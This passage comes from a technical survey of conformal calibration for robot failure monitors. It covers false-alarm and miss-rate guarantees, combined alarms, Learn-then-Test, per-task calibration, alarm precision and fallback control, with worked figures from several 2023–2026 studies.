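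**Episodes longer than any calibrated one.** A band needs a threshold at every step, but episodes differ in length. In the sorting task of Römer and colleagues, the average episode had 47 planning steps and the limit was 75. If the band ends with the longest calibration episode, the proof does not cover alarms raised after that step. The lengths of normal episodes are exchangeable too, so a new one outlasts all n calibration episodes with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Even if every such episode ended in a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would rise by at most 2.0 percentage points with 50 calibration episodes, or 9.1 with ten.

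Liu and colleagues handle this case without weakening the proof. They extend short calibration episodes by repeating the last score, and they keep the last threshold for all later steps. The mean and width curves are then flat after the longest episode in set A, so we can compute the largest scaled deviation of any episode in the same way, however long it is. Cutting the calibration episodes short and letting the monitor run on would be dangerous, because the calibration would not have counted alarms after the cut.

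**Normalised time.** Contact may come at step 80 in one episode and at step 120 in another. To align the episodes, Liu and colleagues rescale each calibration episode to run from 0 to 100% progress. The length of the current episode is unknown while the monitor is running, so they estimate progress by dividing the current step by the average length of the successful calibration episodes.

The calibration episodes and the new episode therefore go through different calculations, so their largest deviations are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the average length is 200 steps and normal scores peak halfway through, when the arm touches the block. A slow but normal episode of 300 steps peaks at step 150. In calibration, we would place this peak at 50%, where the band is high. At runtime, the monitor places it at 150/200, or 75%, where the band is lower, so it may raise a false alarm.

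The remedy is to divide the step numbers in set B by an average length computed from set A, exactly as the monitor will do for a new episode. Mistimed peaks would then also occur in the calibration, and the band would widen to allow for them, making the monitor less sensitive. Using the raw step number also preserves the proof, with the same loss of sensitivity. Römer and colleagues note that a robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt falls behind the usual schedule, and that a constant threshold may work better if there are several normal schedules.

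The band of Liu and colleagues performed better with normalised time than with raw step numbers, although normalising time weakens the proof. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on OpenVLA and from 0.83 to 0.84 on π0. Liu and colleagues accept the loss of the guarantee and measure the false-alarm rate on separate test episodes instead.

### Monitors that combine several alarms

A system can combine two monitors by raising an alarm only when both do (AND) or when either does (OR). The two rules affect the guarantee very differently.

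When two monitors are combined with AND, every false alarm of the combined system is also a false alarm of each monitor. So if either monitor has a per-episode false-alarm rate of at most alpha, the combined system does too, however the two scores depend on each other. This is why Römer and colleagues can claim the same bound for their combined monitor as for its parts. Their monitor requires both scores to be above their thresholds at the same step. The argument also covers the looser version that Liu and colleagues tested, which raises an alarm once each monitor has raised one at any point in the episode. Only one of the two monitors needs a calibrated threshold for the bound to hold.

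The OR rule raises the limit to 2 × alpha, and Liu and colleagues' monitor came close to it in the 15% test, which used OpenVLA. The table also gives their counts for π0 and the failures each rule caught.

| Rule | OpenVLA: alarms in 75 successes | OpenVLA: alarms in 75 failures | π0: alarms in 90 successes | π0: alarms in 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of current failures | 14 | 45 | 2 | 47 |
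| Predictor of future failures | 13 | 58 | 2 | 42 |
| Either (OR) | 21 | 62 | 3 | 51 |
| Both (AND) | 6 | 41 | 1 | 38 |

On OpenVLA, combining the monitors with OR instead of AND caught 21 more failures and raised 15 more false alarms. On π0, it caught 13 more failures and raised only two more false alarms. Individually, the monitors raised false alarms in 19% and 17% of successes on OpenVLA, above the 15% target, and in 2% on π0, below it. Some of this spread is expected, because a calibrated rate varies with the episodes in the calibration set.

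Römer and colleagues found OR far less attractive. With functional bands, their OR version left only 18% of the successful episodes without an alarm, compared with 84% for AND. With the constant threshold it left 43%, and with separate thresholds 5%. Doubling the average target of 5.5% would give only 11%, but the OR version with bands raised false alarms in 82% of successes. By the union bound, at least one of the two scores must have raised false alarms in 41% or more of them. The novelty score is more likely responsible, because it is meant to react to altered settings and most of the test successes had them. The AND version avoided most of these false alarms because the action score usually did not also raise an alarm.

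The false-alarm guarantee for an OR system must also account for every monitor in it. Alongside STAC, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* uses a vision-language model to assess from images of the scene whether the robot is making progress. If an alarm from either can stop the robot, a bound on STAC's false alarms does not cover the whole system, and the model's own false-alarm rate has to be added.

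There are two ways to keep an OR system at the target rate. The simpler one is to give each monitor half of alpha. At an overall target of 5%, each monitor then needs a threshold at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 episodes instead of 19. The other is to calibrate the two monitors together. For each episode in set B, we compute each monitor's largest scaled deviation and keep the larger of the two. One conformal quantile of these values then serves as the multiplier c for both bands. At least one monitor raises an alarm exactly when the larger deviation exceeds c, which happens in at most a fraction alpha of normal episodes. This method uses the actual overlap between the monitors, while splitting alpha relies on the union bound, which assumes the worst case.

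The same idea makes AND systems more sensitive. If both monitors have to agree at the same step, we take the smaller of the two scaled deviations at each step and then the largest of these over the episode. This gives a lower threshold than separate calibration, so the system detects more failures at the same guaranteed false-alarm rate. The AND rule of Liu and colleagues had room for this improvement, since it raised false alarms in 8% of OpenVLA's successes against a target of 15%.

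## How far one calibrated monitor can miss its target

The false-alarm bound from calibrating on whole episodes is marginal, meaning it averages over the calibration set as well as the new episode. But a user records one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold. If that set contains unusually few high scores, the threshold is too low, and the monitor raises too many false alarms for as long as it is in use.

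A monitor's true rate is its per-episode false-alarm rate once its threshold is fixed. In the earlier example with 50 calibration episodes and a 10% target, the 9.8% false-alarm probability is the average true rate over all the calibration sets the user might have recorded.

### The distribution of the true rate

Suppose the normal episodes are independent draws from one distribution and their maxima have no ties. Pick a rate x, such as 10%, and let t be the score that a fraction x of normal episodes exceed. The monitor's true rate is above x exactly when its threshold lies below t. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest of n recorded maxima, this happens when at least k of them lie below t, or in other words when at most n − k lie above it. Each recorded maximum lies above t with probability x, so the number above t follows a binomial distribution:

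P(true rate > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ n − k).

The same formula gives the upper tail of the Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution, a standard distribution on [0, 1]. The true rate therefore follows that distribution however the scores are distributed. Its mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which matches the marginal result. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves the binomial condition and shows that it also follows from the older statistical theory of tolerance regions.

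For n = 50 and a target of 10%, k is 46 and the distribution is Beta(5, 46). About 43% of calibration sets give a monitor whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, and 11% give one whose true rate exceeds 15%. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from 4% to 17%. For a sorting arm that completes 180 episodes an hour, that range means 7 to 31 unnecessary stops an hour, when the user asked for at most 18.

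If a factory copies one threshold to a hundred identical arms, an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. If each arm is calibrated on its own 50 recordings, some arms will stop too often and others rarely, but the false-alarm rate across the factory will be close to 9.8%.

### A guarantee for the monitor in use

Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, the monitor's true false-alarm rate is at most alpha with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the calibration set. To get this guarantee, we raise k until the binomial probability above, evaluated at x = alpha, is at most delta.

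With 50 calibration episodes, a 10% target for the false-alarm rate and 90% confidence, setting the threshold at the 48th smallest episode maximum narrowly fails, because the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% in 11.2% of calibration sets. The 49th smallest passes, because the true rate exceeds 10% in only 3.4% of sets. Setting alpha to 4% in conformal software gives this second threshold.

The table gives the standard conformal threshold for a 10% target and the one that provides 90% confidence, both counted from the smallest maximum.

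| Calibration episodes | Standard threshold | Chance that its true rate exceeds 10% | Its average false-alarm rate | Threshold for 90% confidence | Its average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 35% | 9.1% | none | – |
| 22 | 21st | 34% | 8.7% | 22nd | 4.3% |
| 50 | 46th | 43% | 9.8% | 49th | 3.9% |
| 100 | 91st | 45% | 9.9% | 95th | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 48% | 10.0% | 913th | 8.8% |

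With more calibration episodes, the standard threshold's true false-alarm rate tends to be closer to the 10% target. The standard deviation of the true rate is about 4 percentage points with 50 episodes and 1 point with 1,000. However, more episodes do not make the true rate less likely to exceed the target. That chance approaches one half, because the rate falls above and below 10% about equally often.

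With 50 episodes, the stricter threshold lowers the monitor's average false-alarm rate to 3.9%, well below what the user was prepared to accept, but it misses failures with moderately high scores that the looser one would catch. How many it misses depends on the score. If the maximum scores of normal episodes follow a bell curve and those of failures follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, a threshold with a 9.8% false-alarm rate catches 76% of failures and one with a 3.9% rate catches 59%.

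The minimum calibration set also grows. Even a threshold set at the largest recorded maximum gives 90% confidence only if (1 − alpha)^n is at most 0.1, which takes 22 episodes for a 10% target, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%, compared with 9, 19 and 99 for the marginal guarantee. Vovk also derives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) to the target, but the exact binomial formula is tighter. For a standard threshold from 50 episodes, the simpler bound limits the true rate only to 25% at 90% confidence, while the exact calculation limits it to 15%. With the simpler bound, certifying a 10% rate would take more than 115 episodes.

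All of this assumes that the user fixes alpha before calibration. Someone who decides case by case how small a conformal p-value must be needs a guarantee that holds at every level at once. The Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues provides this by enlarging the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are all valid for the calibration set in use. They recommend this adjustment when one reference set screens many later observations, but in their experiment it missed more anomalies, as such adjustments usually do.

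### Testing candidate thresholds

The Beta calculation covers only false alarms. A user may also want a guaranteed detection rate, but moving the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces detections. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2021) handles both requirements by treating calibration as a series of statistical tests.

The user first lists candidate thresholds. For each one, the procedure tests the hypothesis that its true false-alarm rate exceeds alpha. If c of the n calibration episodes would have set off an alarm at that threshold, the p-value is P(Bin(n, alpha) ≤ c), the probability of c or fewer alarms if the true rate were exactly alpha. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is at most alpha, and the procedure certifies the threshold.

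Testing many candidates at a level of 10% each would certify some bad ones by chance. Dividing the level by the number of candidates prevents this but is stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead test the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first one that fails its test. A bad threshold can then be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has probability at most delta, so the level need not be divided. With probability at least 1 − delta, all the certified thresholds are good, so the user may choose whichever of them detects the most failures on the same calibration data.

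When it controls only false alarms, this procedure gives the threshold we already have. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it. With 50 episodes and a 10% target, the p-value is 3.4% for a threshold that one recorded maximum exceeds and 11.2% for a threshold that two exceed. At 90% confidence the procedure stops between these, so the lowest threshold it certifies is the 49th smallest maximum, apart from rounding to the list of candidates.

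The procedure's advantage appears when we also test for missed failures. A second binomial test counts how many recorded failures each threshold would have missed, and a threshold must pass both tests. Very low thresholds then fail the false-alarm test, and very high ones fail the missed-failure test. If no threshold passes both, the procedure returns none.

The good region lies somewhere in the middle, so there is no obvious place to start. The usual solution is to start from several places and divide delta between them, which makes each test much stricter. With 80 recorded successes and a 20% target, the conformal threshold leaves 15 successes above it. A single sequence at 90% confidence allows 10 above the threshold, and 40 starting points, each tested at a level of 0.25%, allow 6.

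### A test on fourteen runs

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this procedure with the conformal thresholds that most robot monitors use. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the internal activations of a robot policy, in this experiment NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and outputs a failure score. It learns from the part of each failed episode before the failure. A video model labeled the moment when each failed episode visibly went wrong, and a failure counts as detected early if the alarm comes no later than that moment.

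The experiment used 218 simulated manipulation tasks, and each of its 14 runs held out some of them. Three runs held out 43 individual tasks, three held out 56 tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways, and eight each held out one skill, such as pushing buttons. Episodes from the remaining, familiar tasks supplied the training data, a calibration set with 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures, and a test set of about the same size.

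The next table shows results for the two conformal methods, which are the constant threshold from episode maxima and the functional band. Each cell gives the average false-alarm rate over the 14 runs, with the number of runs that met the target in brackets.

| Target | Episode maximum, familiar tasks | Episode maximum, unseen tasks | Band, familiar tasks | Band, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
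| 10% | 9.3% (8) | 15.6% (7) | 9.8% (10) | 14.9% (5) |
| 15% | 14.2% (8) | 25.8% (2) | 13.2% (9) | 21.9% (4) |
| 20% | 19.2% (8) | 37.2% (3) | 18.0% (11) | 30.7% (3) |
| 25% | 25.1% (8) | 48.7% (1) | 22.7% (11) | 42.5% (1) |
| 30% | 28.6% (8) | 56.9% (0) | 27.8% (10) | 54.1% (1) |
| 40% | 37.6% (9) | 69.8% (0) | 38.7% (9) | 74.0% (0) |
| 50% | 46.1% (10) | 79.2% (0) | 49.0% (7) | 83.1% (0) |

On familiar tasks, the episode maximum behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. At the 20% target, its false-alarm rate averaged 19.2% and met the target in 8 of 14 runs (57%). Podolinsky and colleagues say such figures give a false sense of safety. That criticism is fair for a user who assumes the 20% target holds for their particular monitor, but the method did not fail, because with 80 calibration successes the Beta law puts the true rate at or below 20% in 54% of runs.

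The measured rates also contain noise from testing. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that finite samples add noise twice, once when the calibration set determines the true rate and again when the test set is used to estimate it. If both sets hold 80 successes, each source contributes a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and together they give 6.2. The measured rates varied by 7.2 points between runs. Allowing for both sources, we would expect 58% of runs to appear to meet the target, and 57% did. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats the noise from testing as negligible only above about a million test cases, far more than any robot experiment uses.

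Learn-then-Test had to certify a false-alarm rate and an early-detection rate together, at 90% confidence. The last two columns give the average rates on unseen tasks and the number of certified runs that met the target on those tasks.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified, of 14 | False-alarm rate, familiar tasks | False-alarm rate, unseen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
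|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 | – | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 5.3% | 9.8% (6 of 7) | 27.1% (5 of 7) |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 10.4% | 15.5% (5 of 7) | 37.0% (4 of 7) |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 12.4% | 22.7% (6 of 8) | 49.2% (6 of 8) |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 15.2% | 24.5% (6 of 7) | 50.6% (4 of 7) |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 24.1% | 43.3% (6 of 10) | 66.6% (8 of 10) |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 31.1% | 59.2% (4 of 10) | 77.6% (9 of 10) |

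On familiar tasks, all seven certified runs met both targets. This is encouraging but weak evidence on its own, since it would happen one time in ten even if each run had only a 72% chance of success. For each false-alarm target, the reported early-detection target is the highest that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs, which partly explains why 7 of 14 runs were certified. A lower detection target might have been certifiable in more runs.

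The certified thresholds were much stricter than needed to meet the targets. At the 20% target, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged 10.4%, and the monitor detected 58% of failures early, compared with 73% for the episode maximum.

This margin also seems to explain most of the advantage on unseen tasks, where none of the guarantees apply. A user could have got nearly the same monitor by setting the episode-maximum method's target to 10% instead of 20%. With that target, its false-alarm rate averaged 9.3% on familiar tasks and 15.6% on unseen ones, and its early detection on unseen tasks was 35.3%. The corresponding figures for Learn-then-Test at 20% were 10.4%, 15.5% and 37.0%. The comparison is rough because the Learn-then-Test averages leave out the runs in which it abstained, which may well be the harder ones. Still, I see no sign in these numbers that the certified thresholds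 work better on unfamiliar tasks than equally strict conformal ones.

Unlike a smaller alpha, Learn-then-Test gives a warning before deployment if the score cannot support the requested pair of rates. The conformal methods return a threshold whenever the calibration set is large enough for the target, however few failures that threshold would catch.

At the 20% target, the episode-maximum threshold averaged a 37.2% false-alarm rate on unseen tasks, 18 points above its rate on familiar tasks. Unlucky calibration draws cannot explain a gap that large in an average of 14 runs, because the standard deviation of a single run is only 7 points. The exact shares of runs that met a target on unseen tasks are less reliable. The three runs of each of the first two kinds share the same held-out tasks, so the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

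### One rate for many tasks

The familiar-task figures also pool episodes from 159 to 209 tasks. Pooling tasks can hide unequal false-alarm rates, as the earlier mixture of usual and moved boxes could. If one threshold serves a robot that spends half its time sorting blocks and half stacking them, an overall rate of 10% could mean no false alarms during sorting and false alarms in 20% of successful stacking episodes.

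The remedy is to calibrate each task separately. The monitor compares a new stacking episode only with recorded stacking episodes, which is possible because it has the instruction from the start. Vovk proved that the error rate within each category then stays at or below the target, as long as the rule that assigns categories does not depend on the calibration data.

Calibrating each task separately multiplies the number of recordings needed. For a 10% false-alarm target, ten tasks need 90 normal episodes instead of 9 for the marginal guarantee, and 220 instead of 22 for 90% confidence of meeting the target on each task. Researchers usually have fewer than 22 per task. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, calibrated on 20 successful episodes per task in simulation and 10 per task on a real robot. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li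 and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, also used 20 per task.

With so few episodes, chance can reintroduce the differences in false-alarm rate between tasks that separate calibration was meant to remove. The table shows the true false-alarm rate of a monitor calibrated for one task with a 10% target.

| Episodes for the task | Average true rate | Middle nine tenths of true rates | Chance of exceeding 10% |
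|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.5% to 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.8% to 22% | 39% |

A robot with ten tasks and 20 episodes for each would therefore have, on average, four monitors that exceed the 10% false-alarm target. Twenty episodes are also slightly too few for the repair described above, because even setting the threshold at the largest of the 20 maxima leaves a 12% chance of exceeding the target, or 88% confidence.

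VLA-TuG had too little data to calibrate each task separately. In simulation there was less than one calibration success per familiar task. On the real robot each run had 12 to 14 successes across seven tasks, about two per task. Podolinsky and colleagues left the real robot out of the calibration comparison because Learn-then-Test could not have certified any pair of targets in half of the runs.

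Pooling and separate calibration thus produce errors of similar size, but the error from pooling is systematic. If stacking has higher normal scores, its false-alarm rate stays too high however many episodes we record, and the same people deal with the extra alarms every day. The error from small separate sets is random and shrinks as we record more episodes. I would calibrate separately when the tasks' normal scores clearly differ, and pool otherwise. A few normal episodes held out from calibration can show whether they differ. If 7 out of 20 successful stacking episodes exceed a pooled threshold meant for 10%, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a true rate of 10% would produce at least 7 only about once in 400 times.

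Some methods fall between calibrating each task separately and pooling all tasks. One is to group tasks by the kind of motion, using the training data to form the groups. Five tasks with 20 episodes each then share 100 calibration episodes, and the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate falls from 6 percentage points to 3, although differences between tasks in the group remain. Another is to rescale each task's scores, using the mean and spread of its scores in separate episodes, and calibrate one threshold on the rescaled scores of all tasks. The marginal guarantee still holds because the rescaling is fixed before calibration. No single task has a guarantee of its own, but the tasks' rates should lie closer together. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) proposes supplementing very small calibration sets with synthetic data, which for a robot could mean simulated episodes.

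Finer categories eventually stop being useful. If the false-alarm rate had to hold for every exact starting position of the blocks, there would be no calibration episodes to compare with, because no position recurs exactly. Vovk proved that a predictor with this kind of guarantee, valid for any distribution of the data, must give predictions so wide that they are almost useless.

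## Missed failures and the meaning of an alarm

A bound on the false-alarm rate does not limit the miss rate, which is the share of failures that occur without a timely alarm. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every such bound but misses every failure.

Most robot monitors nevertheless aim to bound only false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) both set thresholds from normal episodes alone. Podolinsky and colleagues list six other recent systems with conformal thresholds, none of which guarantees a detection rate.

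### Calibrating on failures

Conformal calibration can limit the miss rate if we use failures instead of normal episodes. Suppose we have one score from each of m recorded failures, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is the j-th smallest failure score, the monitor misses a new failure exactly when its score falls below that value, which by the rank argument has probability j/(m + 1). To keep it at or below a target epsilon, we choose

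j = ⌊epsilon × (m + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 failures and a 5% target, j is 1 and the threshold is the lowest recorded failure score. With 18 failures j is 0, and only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the target.

Each kind of calibration bounds one error rate but not the other. Suppose again that normal scores follow a bell curve and failure scores follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate then misses 36% of failures, and a threshold with a 5% miss rate raises false alarms in 36% of normal episodes. Only a score that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors.

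The calibration must also account for timing. If we used the highest score of each failed episode, an alarm raised after the block had hit the floor would count as a detection. We can instead use the score at a moment when an alarm would still be useful, such as just before the failure. A monitor that stays silent through that moment is also silent at that moment, so the bound on the probability of silence then also applies to the whole episode up to that point.

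### Warnings tuned on a few dozen unsafe cases

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to come too close. A model predicts where the other vehicle will go, and the score is the predicted distance, with vehicles in the direction of travel counted as closer. A situation is unsafe if the true distance later falls below a limit. The method calibrates on unsafe situations only, and warns the driver unless the predicted distance is larger than in nearly all of them.

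Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most epsilon + 1/(m + 1). The extra term appears because their algorithm rounds up where the formula above rounds down. Users subtract this term from their target miss rate to choose epsilon. A 5% target then needs at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough in practice.

They also prove that no method of this kind can work with far fewer unsafe examples. If a rule uses only the rank of the new score among m unsafe examples and guarantees a miss rate of epsilon, it must raise an alarm in at least a fraction 1 − (m + 1) × epsilon of safe situations. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, the rule must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations, however good the score.

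Luo and colleagues contrast the 1/epsilon examples their method needs with the 1/epsilon² needed under standard statistical learning theory. For a 5% miss rate at 90% confidence, their formula for the standard approach gives about 460 unsafe examples. This comparison overstates the reduction in examples because the formula relies on a loose inequality. The exact binomial calculation from the previous section requires only 45, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee.

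They tested the driver warning on two public collections of recorded drives, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes from Lyft. Because vehicles in the same scene influence each other, the researchers drew only one trajectory from each scene. The calibration sets contained about 50 to 70 unsafe examples. Averaged over 100 random splits, miss rates were within one or two percentage points of the target, and the system warned in well below 1% of safe situations in the Boston and Singapore data.

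The miss rate varied widely around these averages. On the Lyft data with a 4% target, its variance across splits was 0.0019. Luo and colleagues regard this as very low, but the standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Part of the spread is noise from small test sets. Luo and colleagues note that a marginal guarantee may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, whose cars could all miss failures together.

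A second experiment used a robot gripper and counted a failed grasp as unsafe. The score was a neural network's predicted probability that a grasp would succeed. At a 5% miss rate, the system raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps, and at a 10% miss rate, on 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still met its bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of good grasps.

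### Unsafe states that people point out

The driver warning relies on a measurable definition of danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person instead watches the robot and stops any run that starts to look unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an error state. The monitor's score is the distance from the current state to the nearest error state minus the distance to the nearest state from a safe run, and a low score raises an alert.

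To set the threshold, the method computes the same score for each error state against the other error states and takes the k-th smallest value, with k from the usual formula and epsilon in place of alpha. Using the same data to define the score and calibrate it would normally break the rank argument, but the researchers prove that the argument still holds here because the nearest-neighbour rule treats all error states alike. Every recorded failure can therefore be used for both steps.

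Each unsafe run ends at its error state, so the bound at that state covers the whole run, however the steps are correlated. If the policy reaches an unsafe state in a fraction β of runs, the probability that a run becomes unsafe without a warning is at most epsilon × β. For example, if a policy fails in 5% of runs and the user accepts failures without a warning in 1% of runs, a miss rate of 20% is low enough.

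The first test used a simulated quadcopter that collided in 52% of flights. Its controller did not know about the obstacles in the room. The researchers calibrated on 25 collisions and repeated the whole procedure 20 times, with 500 test flights each time. The share of flights that collided without a warning stayed within the bound. Using safe and unsafe states together gave fewer false alarms than using either alone. Among several standard classifiers, only a random forest with balanced classes performed similarly.

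The second test used a quadcopter that steered by camera through a gate in a photorealistic simulation. One of the researchers watched 200 videos and stopped 45 in which the quadcopter seemed likely to miss the gate. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 30 of these and 100 safe flights, and it met its miss-rate target on average for every image representation they tried. The same person labelled the calibration and test videos, so the result measures the monitor's agreement with that person, who may have misjudged whether some flights would have missed the gate.

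*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to flight testing, where pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. A pilot needs the alarm before the aircraft reaches its limit, so the monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and scores the prediction. The calibration scores come from 0.25 seconds before each failure, so the bound covers alarms that come at least that early.

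The experiment used only simulated flights, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 50 unsafe runs with randomly varied aircraft parameters, repeated this for ten datasets, and tested on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed below the target. Only one alternative raised fewer false alarms. It compared the predicted acceleration directly with the limit, so a direct check is preferable when the limit is known and easy to compute. A pilot would probably need an earlier alarm, because the 0.25 seconds of warning is about the time a person needs to react to a simple signal.

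### The shortage of failure data

Most monitors are calibrated on successes, mainly because failures are dangerous and expensive to collect. Xu and colleagues add that a classifier trained on some failures may not recognise others. When they ran a single policy on the simple task of putting a square on a peg, it failed in six ways, including dropping the square early, dropping it late and placing it at a tilt. They also cite a project that needed about 2,000 robot runs to train a failure classifier.

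Setting a threshold takes far fewer failures than training a classifier, but gathering them takes more episodes as the policy improves. Collecting 19 failures takes about 38 episodes if the policy fails half the time, about 380 if it fails 5% of the time, and about 3,800 if it fails 0.5% of the time.

Engineers can collect some failures in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. They can also make failures more common in the calibration data without weakening the miss-rate guarantee, because the method ignores safe examples. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by changing the proportion of unsafe examples. On a real robot, a person can stop the run before any damage occurs and label it a failure. Simulated and interrupted failures must still produce scores like those of real failures, which neither approach guarantees.

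New kinds of failure remain a problem. In the quadcopter experiments, the monitor was calibrated at a 5% miss rate using only flights that started in one half of the room. As more test flights started in the other half and hit different pillars, the miss rate rose well above 5%. When a quarter of the calibration flights came from the other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starting positions. The guarantee therefore covers the kinds of failure in the calibration set and tolerates changes in their frequency fairly well.

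A user can add a novelty monitor, calibrated on normal episodes, to catch some failures that nobody has recorded. Under the OR rule, the system raises an alarm when either monitor does, so it misses only the failures that both miss. The miss-rate bound therefore still holds, but the system raises more false alarms.

### How often an alarm is true

Neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate is the probability that an alarm indicates a real failure. This probability, the precision, also depends on how often the policy fails. Let π be the failure rate, D the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and F the false-alarm rate. A fraction π × D of all episodes are failures with an alarm, and a fraction (1 − π) × F are successes with an alarm. The precision is the share of failures among all episodes with an alarm:

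P(failure | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The table applies the formula to a monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. The counts are for 10,000 episodes.

| Failure rate | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm | Probability that an alarm is true | Probability of failure without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 18% |
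| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The monitor is equally accurate in all three rows, but failures are so rare in the last one that false alarms on successful episodes far outnumber true alarms. At that failure rate, a sorting arm that completes 180 episodes an hour would stop about 19 times an hour, and fewer than one of those stops would be for a real failure. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% without any loss of detection. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 249 normal episodes.

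Conformal calibration limits the probability of an alarm given that the episode succeeds. It does not give the alarm's precision, which is the probability of failure given an alarm and also depends on the detection rate and the failure rate. The two are easy to confuse. *SAFE*, for example, guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful episodes but also states that when a score leaves its functional band, one can "declare a failure with nominal confidence" 1 − alpha. In statistical testing, such phrases refer to the error rate of the test, but an operator would naturally read 90% confidence as a 90% chance that the robot is failing.

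In the example above, alpha is 10%, so the mistaken reading gives 90% in every row, but the true values range from 89% to 3.9%. If the score were random, the detection rate would equal the false-alarm rate, and an alarm would leave the probability of failure unchanged. If the policy never failed, every alarm would be false.

The mistake is hard to notice on benchmarks because they contain so many failures. At a failure rate of 50%, the wrong answer, 90%, is close to the correct one. Podolinsky and colleagues had to add a harder benchmark to one of their test suites because the policies did not fail often enough.

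They also show how to guarantee a minimum precision. If the false-alarm rate is at most α, the detection rate is at least β, and a fraction π of episodes fail, the precision is at least πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α). A method that bounds only false alarms gives no useful minimum, because β could be zero. Podolinsky and colleagues obtained minimums of 58 to 71% for their monitor VLA-TuG, and these held in every certified run on familiar tasks. These minimums depend on the failure rate in the experiment, where more than half of the calibration episodes were failures. With the certified targets of 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, the minimum is about 70% at that failure rate but only 8% if the policy fails in 5% of episodes. Using the formula therefore requires an estimate of the failure rate in deployment, or at least a lower limit on it.

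### From an alarm to a safe outcome

The guarantee covers only the warning, so even a true and timely alarm does not ensure safety, because the response can fail. The quadcopter study with unknown obstacles tested a backup controller that took over after an alert and steered towards paths that had been flown safely before. In 50 flights, it cut collisions from 52% to 14%. With a 10% miss rate, missed failures alone would account for collisions in at most 5.2% of flights. Collision rates in larger tests came closer to 5.2%.

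*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) extends the guarantee from the alarm to the response that follows it. The method is for machines that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. The network is usually accurate but can fail in unfamiliar conditions such as heavy rain. The method combines a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available with a monitor calibrated to trigger that fallback in time.

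The controller requires a recovery set, a set of states where the machine can stay safe without its camera. For a delivery drone this could be standing in a field, and for a taxiing aircraft, standing still on the runway. At every step the controller plans both its normal route and a fallback that ends in the recovery set. The fallback must work for every disturbance within known limits and every position error within a chosen tolerance. Both plans begin with the same action, so the machine can still switch to the fallback at the next step.

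Planning the fallback in advance changes normal behaviour. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The controller that planned ahead slowed the drone and kept a landing site on the near side within reach until it found a safe way to reach one on the far side. When another controller planned its fallback only after the vision system failed, the drone crash-landed on the road.

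Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays within its safety limits if the alarm sounds by the first step where the position error exceeds the tolerance. Only a missed alarm can lead to a violation, so the calibration needs just one score per episode, taken at that first fault. They apply the algorithm of Luo and colleagues to these scores. With m recorded faults, the probability that the machine stays safe for the whole episode is at least 1 − epsilon − 1/(m + 1).

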